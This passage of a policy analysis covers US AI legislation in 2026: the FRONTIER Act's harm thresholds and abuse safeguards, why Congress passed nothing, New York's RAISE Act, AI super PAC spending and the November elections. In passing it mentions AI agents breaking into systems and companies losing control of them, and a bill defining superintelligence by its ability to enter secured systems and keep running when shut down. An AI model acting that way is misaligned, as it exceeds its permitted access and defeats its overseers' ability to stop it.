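One objection to the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft is that their harm thresholds, 50 people and $1 billion, are too high. As far as the public knows, the summer's break-ins came nowhere near either figure. The FRONTIER Act also counts only harm from a single incident, so 200 separate attacks costing $10 million each would do $2 billion in damage without any of them qualifying. A model almost certain to kill 40 people wouldn't qualify either, while one with a small chance of killing 60 might. The AI Kill Switch Act has lower thresholds, 10 deaths and $100 million in damage, but counts only harm that has already happened.

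The high figures are easier to defend because the FRONTIER Act applies to risks, so Commerce can act before anyone dies. Many models that are good at hacking could conceivably help someone do $100 million in damage, so a threshold that low might let officials suspend almost any of them. Congress could also deal with smaller harms through lawsuits. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) mentions two bills, one from Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy and one from Trahan, that would make companies liable when their agents hack someone.

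Defining "material" might matter more than changing the figures, because the FRONTIER Act doesn't say how likely a catastrophe has to be. If a one in a thousand chance of 5,000 deaths is material, Commerce could probably act against several of today's best models. If the chance has to be one in ten, Commerce might never be able to show with current tests that a model meets that threshold. Congress would leave that decision to the Secretary and later to the courts.

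The FRONTIER Act's threshold applies to its emergency power but not to all incident reports. Developers would have to report a loss of control even if nobody got hurt, which California's law generally doesn't require. Commerce could then order a new assessment of a very large developer's safeguards. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, such an assessment might have been more useful than arguing about whether the agents could have killed 50 people.

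### The danger of abuse

Officials could use a blocking power to punish or extort companies. Anthropic had more reason than most to worry about this, after the June letter and its dispute with the Pentagon. To address the risk, its draft requires a judge's approval and excludes every other agency.

The FRONTIER Act also has safeguards against abuse. Its orders would expire, unlike Lutnick's June letter. His department would have to give Congress a copy of any emergency order within three days and publish every final order, with redactions where necessary. In his office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Rep. Jay Obernolte says the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road".

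But a determined Secretary could still do a lot of damage. The Secretary has to consult the new under secretary but can ignore the advice. A provisional order can last 45 days without court review, and the Fable episode lasted only 18 days. The bill lets companies go to court earlier if they claim that the emergency power itself is unconstitutional, but probably not if they claim only that a particular order was political revenge. A company preparing to launch a product or sell shares might accept almost any demand to avoid a 45-day ban.

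The FRONTIER Act would stop officials, including the president, from using other laws to block a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This wouldn't necessarily have prevented the June letter, because Lutnick cited the risk that foreign military intelligence users would get the models, and he could have called that a different reason. Oddly, companies would have more protection when officials claimed a catastrophe was near than when they claimed something less serious.

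Requiring a judge's approval first, as Anthropic proposes, is the better protection against abuse, but it delays action in an emergency. A compromise would let Commerce act immediately and have a court review the order after a week, so the company wouldn't have to wait more than six weeks for an independent decision.

To avoid government abuse, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require a kill switch that companies control, as Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*. This would help if a company lost control of its model and wanted to stop it, but not if the company didn't want to stop it.

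### Why no bill passed before the elections

President Trump was the biggest obstacle. He dismissed the danger as a hoax, insisted that a strong president was guardrail enough, and wrote on 14 September that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", Roll Call reports. The June letter partly supports this last claim but also shows how uncertain that power is. Trump had another reason to dislike the FRONTIER Act, which would have limited what he and his officials could do on their own.

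House Speaker Mike Johnson agreed with him. Johnson said companies "can self-police" and should slow down if they wanted to, but that a moratorium would make America lose its lead over China. None of the main bills would have imposed a moratorium, so this was a better argument against the superintelligence ban than against an emergency power. Some Republicans disagreed with Trump about the danger. Senator Thom Tillis rejected the word "hoax", but he wanted the industry to write the rules first and Congress to turn some into law.

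Congress also had little time. About 15 weeks passed between OpenAI's disclosure and the election on 3 November, and legislators spent much of that time away from Washington. Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI before the August break because he wanted to focus on child safety. In mid-September, Everett and Gold described the window before the election as "essentially shut". Kennedy told them that a broader AI bill was impossible before the election and probably in the session after it. When the press learned of Anthropic's draft in October, members of Congress had already gone home to campaign.

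Lawmakers who wanted legislation couldn't agree on a bill. Bullis (2026) notes in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that dozens of AI bills were already before the two chambers. The main proposals differed on which of three departments should lead. Trahan defended her choice of Commerce, saying it would put AI safety "out in the open where the public can see it" instead of inside the national security agencies. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts on testing, while Republicans stressed the industry's role.

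Preemption divided them further, because several drafts would override state laws, which some Democrats and safety groups wouldn't accept. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, opposed preemption if the federal standard was weak, and she wasn't part of his talks with Thune and Klobuchar. On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the senators might not even introduce a bill before the election.

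These obstacles reinforced each other. Thune had little reason to spend scarce Senate time on a bill that divided his party and that Trump might veto. Democrats had less reason to accept preemption in September because they could hope for a better deal after the election. It is hard to say which obstacle mattered most, but Trump's support would probably have made several of the others easier to overcome.

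### Harm without deaths

The July break-ins largely fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event, and they changed what politicians did. On 6 August Lieu cited the continuing hacks as a reason to pass his bill that year, according to CNBC's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). The FRONTIER Act began with a handful of cosponsors and had 11 by mid-November, Crowell & Moring report. But that is a small share of the House's 435 members, and several Republican senators said after their policy lunch on 15 September that they hadn't discussed AI regulation in depth.

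The drug laws of 1938 and 1962 both followed deaths or severe injuries that anyone could understand, and nobody could dismiss the deaths of the children who took Massengill's elixir. A break-in at an AI company has no comparable victim. People had to imagine what a more capable agent might do next time to see why it was alarming, and Trump and Johnson could tell them that such fears were exaggerated.

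Lawmakers don't always wait for deaths, though. The Grok scandal led to the EU's ban on AI-made sexual images even though, as far as is known, nobody died. But the scandal had identifiable victims, and EU lawmakers already had a suitable bill under way. The American bills had neither advantage. An attack that closed a bank or a hospital for a week might be enough to make Congress act, even if nobody died, provided the president didn't oppose a law and a bill were ready.

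Deaths might not be enough either. If supporters still disagreed about preemption and which department should be in charge, a disaster could lead to a hurried version of whichever bill had the most powerful sponsor. Like Kefauver's drug law, it might include provisions that had little to do with the disaster.

### Plans made in November

After the elections, members of the House began preparing for the next Congress. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise, Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would, besides softening preemption, add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. These requirements would address Amodei's main worry more directly than the original bill did. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a bipartisan outline of another bill.

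The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would go much further. It would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until the government sets up an agency to protect the public from AI. Its definition of superintelligence includes an AI's ability to get into secured systems without permission and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down. Officials could stop a model under this bill without predicting 50 deaths, but they would have to decide whether an ordinary hacking model met enough of the criteria to count as superintelligent.

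Ro Khanna, another supporter of that ban, plans a bill that would prohibit self-improving models until federal guardrails are in place. It would make company employees criminally liable for deploying unauthorised systems or disabling safeguards. Criminal liability is harsh for an engineer who may not have chosen the launch date, but it could also give her a good reason to refuse an order.

More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which Moran and Beyer lead with George Whitesides. When an AI system malfunctions, the caucus plans to use its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened and advise Congress. A caucus has no power to demand documents, so it will depend on companies and officials talking to it voluntarily.

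## New York's RAISE Act and the 2026 elections

In June 2025, less than nine months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, New York's legislature passed a bill with nearly the same ban on risky releases. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to replace its text with a version that left out the ban. The bill's sponsor in the State Assembly, Alex Bores, then ran for Congress, and a political fund backed by AI investors spent about $8 million to defeat him. He lost his primary in June 2026. Supporters of AI regulation did better in November, as did Democrats in general.

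### What happened to the ban

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version of the RAISE Act that passed in June, barred large developers from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that did something criminal without meaningful human involvement.

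As under SB 1047, the ban would have covered most internal use and left the developer to judge the risk. The state attorney general could have sued for a fine or a court order, apparently even before any harm occurred.

The bill also covered smaller models that a developer trained on a frontier model's output, if the computing for that training cost more than $5 million. This partly addressed Newsom's objection that SB 1047 ignored small models, but it covered only small models that imitated large ones.

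Hochul objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had a point, because the bill didn't specify how much risk was unreasonable. But the replacement removes the duty concerning unreasonable risk instead of defining it. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules.

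The replacement, also published by the New York State Senate, repeals the June text and follows California's SB 53 closely.

| | Passed in June 2025 | Agreed with Hochul |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Those that spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Scale of harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
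| Release | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Developer must publish a report by the time of release |
| Internal use | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Developer must send the state summaries of its risk assessments |
| Model acting on its own | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Loss of control reportable only if it kills or injures someone |
| Largest fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
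| Court orders | Attorney general may seek them | No provision |

The act therefore no longer includes the ban. A large developer must still follow its own safety framework, which has to explain how the developer reviews its safeguards before deciding to deploy a model. As in California, the developer decides what the framework allows.

Under the RAISE Act, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement. This requirement is weaker than a licence, because the statement only has to give the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people. A company that doesn't file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for even the smallest company covered.

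New York's law goes further than California's in some ways. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. It also creates a permanent AI oversight office, funded by large developers, that can add reporting requirements without a new law. Bores called it the strongest AI transparency law in the country, according to EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. The industry group Tech:NYC also welcomed the law, because it largely matched California's.

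The June text was due to take effect 90 days after Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025. She signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. If the two texts are read literally, the ban was in force for about a week in March, which was too short to matter.

The replacement's duties begin on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that large developers must register by that date through a portal the state opened in November. The state also launched a research centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced models independently and help the new office review companies' frameworks. The office's first public report is due in 2028. In September Hochul said she was considering adding emergency kill switches to the law (Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas*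 (2026)). This would restore some of the state power over dangerous models that she gave up in negotiations.

### Two networks and one primary

Bores ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. He campaigned on AI safety and proposed independent testing of frontier models and a possible kill switch. This made him the first big target of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

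Leading the Future began in August 2025 with about $100 million, according to Fortune (2025). *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. The network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. It has one arm for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. It also has a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors, according to Citation Needed, a project that tracks technology money in politics.

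Public First, the rival network co-founded by Brad Carson, who also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, wants stricter rules. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that its nonprofit, Public First Action, has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. WYSU (2026) reports that when Anthropic made its first gift, of $20 million, it said the nonprofit opposed federal efforts to freeze state laws "without adequate federal safeguards". Amodei also gave $1 million himself.

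Anthropic prohibited the use of its gifts on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). The condition may matter less than it seems, because a gift that pays for a group's other work can free other donors' money for campaigns.

Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores. Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to a syndicated report on NDTV Profit. Sledge analysed Federal Election Commission records and found that the two networks together spent $21.3 million on the race, which would put Public First's share closer to $13 million. A crypto executive's super PAC and a group of AI workers and safety supporters added almost $6 million for Bores.

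Bores lost on 23 June, with about 35% of the vote to Micah Lasher's 39%. It is hard to say how much the attacks on him contributed. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* points out that he was always the underdog. Hochul and Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, supported Lasher, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent at least $10 million on Lasher's behalf. The prediction market Kalshi put Bores's chance of winning at 10% when Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025, and at 31% the day before the vote. The attacks had made him nationally known and helped bring in the money that supported him.

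On the other hand, Bores lost even though his allies outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one. The winner, Lasher, was also a critic of the industry. He promised to support a national moratorium on data centre construction, and in his victory speech he said he wouldn't take his cues from "the two big AI companies" on protecting children, jobs and the environment. The primary took place before the July break-ins, so it can't show how an AI safety campaign would have done once AI agents were in the news.

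### A warning to other legislators

An attack on one candidate can influence many others. A state legislator who is considering sponsoring a bill like the RAISE Act and might later run for Congress could be deterred just by knowing what happened to Bores. If the warning reached all 535 voting members of Congress, Leading the Future's $8 million would come to about $15,000 per member, less than the cost of one serious advertising campaign.

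The method comes from Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, which spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024. He lost, and many people credited Fairshake with producing a crypto-friendly Congress. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, said Leading the Future also wanted to "intimidate" legislators into "not sticking their necks out on AI safety", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*.

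The advertisements don't have to mention AI. Those against Bores attacked him for having worked at the data company Palantir, although Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale backs Leading the Future. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the network spent about $372,000 in Texas on an advertisement that called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to "defeat China". A legislator therefore can't protect herself just by taking a popular position on AI, because the network can attack whatever voters like least about her. And because the advertisements may not mention AI, a win for the network's candidate is weak evidence of what voters think of it.

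Super PACs can reward legislators as well as threaten them. Leading the Future supported Jay Obernolte, the Republican co-author of the FRONTIER Act, in his California primary and called the candidates it backed "proven legislative champions" (Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*). It concentrated on primaries because it thought advertising there did more to make candidates known and shape their approach to AI, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, a summary of a TechCrunch article.

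The warning works only if legislators believe the money decided the race, and the evidence for that from New York was weak. The network didn't celebrate Bores's defeat. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, the Republican who had resisted White House pressure over his AI transparency bill, won his state Senate race after openly criticising AI money, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

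The attack also hurt the network's fundraising. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, and that the investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he wouldn't give again. By then Sam Altman was saying that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

### The November results

Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Public First says it spent more than $63 million over the election cycle, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. An independent tracker cited by Stan gives a lower total for AI super PACs, $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, possibly because it excludes spending that wasn't on particular federal races.

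Ten of Public First's 17 candidates for Congress won (59%), compared with 41 of 48 for Leading the Future (85%), which had two races still undecided when the figures came out. But Leading the Future spent only about $10 million on the general election and mostly supported candidates who were expected to win. A group that backed 39 certain winners and won two of nine close races would have the same record. Shortly before the vote, Sledge found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

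Leading the Future did badly in the close races it entered. American Mission spent more than $500,000 on each of two Republicans who lost, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. The biggest loss was in South Carolina, where the Democratic candidate, Annie Andrews, called Republican Senator Darline Graham "Data Center Darline". Graham got 46.5% of the vote in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

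Reports of how much the industry spent on Graham range from just over $2 million to $4.8 million. The lowest figure covers American Mission alone. UA.News reaches $4.8 million by adding Building the Future, a new super PAC closely linked to the network. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* attributes the whole $4.8 million to two arms of Building the Future. NDTV Profit gives $4.1 million for the network. Super PACs report to the Federal Election Commission separately, so the total depends on which committees one counts as part of Leading the Future, and when. The $4.8 million figure is probably the best estimate of what all the linked groups spent.

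The new House will include two members who wrote state AI laws, both elected with Public First's help. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won in San Francisco, where a Democrat was almost certain to win. Public First had given $3 million to a committee that supported him. Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law, won the state's much more closely divided 8th district. He had made support for state AI rules central to his campaign.

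Their wins and Graham's defeat are weak evidence of voters' views on AI, because voters swung to the Democrats almost everywhere. A Republican in a close race was likely to lose no matter who paid for the advertisements. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. If voters had mainly wanted to punish the AI industry, Republicans backed by Public First should have done clearly better than those backed by Leading the Future, and nobody has shown that they did.

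Races between members of the same party are more informative because a national swing between parties can't explain their results. In Los Angeles, Representative Jimmy Gomez lost to a fellow Democrat, Angela Gonzalez-Torres, after Guardrails Alliance, a group critical of the AI industry, spent more than $1 million against him. His loss and Bores's defeat support opposite conclusions, and both races involved many factors besides AI. To isolate the effect of a candidate's position on AI, a researcher would have to compare many candidates from the same party who ran in similar districts but took different positions.

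Winning a seat doesn't guarantee that a network gets what it wants, either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the new Republican governor of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that the network's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, wants "federal guardrails". But the network may not need most legislators to agree with it. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so a minority can block a bill.

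### What voters said about AI

Two in three voters in the NBC exit poll expected AI to do society more harm than good. The Daily Caller News Foundation reports that 56% also considered AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in how they voted. Earlier polls had mostly measured whether people agreed with an idea, rather than whether the subject affected their votes.

The second result still has two weaknesses. It combines AI with data centres, so it could include both voters who fear losing control of superintelligence and voters who don't want a noisy data centre nearby. Voters could also call several issues major factors without saying which one decided their vote.

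Voters also acted directly against data centres. NDTV Profit counts 43 cities that voted to restrict them, while Stan reports that voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures. The counts evidently use different lists, but both show overwhelming opposition where the question was on the ballot. These votes are better evidence of public opinion than the congressional races because people were voting on data centres rather than a party. But places that held such votes probably already had organised opposition, so they may not represent the whole country.

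Data centres also became an issue in larger races. Miller and colleagues report that Gina Hinojosa, elected governor of Texas, and Sherrod Brown in Ohio both appealed to voters' unease about them. Brown, whom Fairshake had made an example of two years earlier, won back a place in the Senate. Legislators may conclude from his career that an industry can't always keep an opponent out of office after removing him.

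People who oppose data centres don't necessarily want limits on releases. Much of their anger is about electricity bills and jobs. A safety test before launch wouldn't lower bills, and it would do little to protect jobs, because a model could pass every test for hacking and biological weapons and still replace many accountants. A politician could satisfy many of these voters by making data centres pay for their own power, without restricting what developers release.

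Restricting data centres could slow AI development, since training takes a lot of computing power, but it would slow safe and dangerous models equally. A company that can't build in one city can usually build in another, and it can keep training in the data centres it already has. The 43 cities together have less control over a release than the European Commission does.

Voters' anger about data centres may still help people who want limits on AI releases. In 2025, governors and child-safety groups who weren't thinking much about frontier models protected California's safety law by defeating the moratorium on state AI rules. Voters who distrust the industry could similarly make it safer for legislators to support mandatory audits. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective told NDTV Profit's source that members of Congress would now be "much more frightened" of voters than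 of pro-AI spending. Jacquez is an advocate, but the November results give legislators a reason to agree with him.

In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). These people might support a delay even if it did not affect their electricity bills. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia attacked "tech titans" who build bunkers while warning that their own product could cause human extinction. In early December, a new group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign of more than $1 million to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement.

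Bores's campaign was the most direct test of whether a candidate can win on AI safety, and he came second. Transformer concluded that the issue wasn't yet a winning one for Democrats, but that opposing the industry might not be catastrophic. His four-point loss as an underdog fits that conclusion, though the July incidents and the companies' warnings in the autumn may since have changed what voters care about.

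### What the new Congress plans

Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027. Lau and colleagues report that the party has promised to investigate AI companies, chip exports, data centres, government surveillance and the industry's ties to the White House. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts said Congress would have to "plant new forests" for all the subpoenas. Democrats and outside groups have signalled that they will also examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

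Investigations are much easier than legislation, because a committee can usually issue a subpoena without 60 senators or the president's signature. Congress could subpoena the White House's unpublished framework for reviewing models, or the evidence behind Lutnick's order against Anthropic. It could also question developers under oath about the July break-ins. None of this would delay a release, but it would show legislators how release decisions are made. However, much of the early effort may go to investigating Nvidia, because a scandal over its dealings with China has dominated the autumn.

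A law to limit releases would still need Republican support. With 56 senators, Democrats are four short of the 60 votes needed for most bills. Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 senators and 290 House members, including at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 30 in the House.

Democrats haven't agreed on what to pass either. The Associated Press lists proposals including federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, mandatory incident reports and kill switches, but found no clear consensus on which would make it into a final bill or whether federal rules should override state laws. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, still sees "real dealmaking potential" because the public is paying more attention and states are passing laws.

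States may well act first. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. In those states, a legislator who wants a law like New York's no longer has to win over a Republican governor or chamber, though a Democratic governor can also weaken or veto a bill, as Hochul and Newsom have done.

Congress is also divided over whether to create a special committee on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, declined in October to rule out a select committee. Lau and colleagues cite a November Semafor report that some future committee leaders were trying to stop it because they didn't want to give up control of AI policy. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wanted a joint House-Senate committee, but on 1 December he lost the contest for Senate Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't said what he thinks of the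 idea.

The committee leaders are defending their own power, but they also have a practical argument. Existing committees have staff and can send bills to the floor, whereas select committees often can only investigate and recommend. A new committee would also need time to hire people who understand the technology. But AI now falls under commerce, security, energy and foreign affairs, and the bills of 2026 already named different departments to take charge. Keeping AI split among separate committees could prolong the dispute over which one should lead. A select committee would be more useful to Democrats if they mainly want to find out what the companies and the administration have done than if they want to pass a law quickly.
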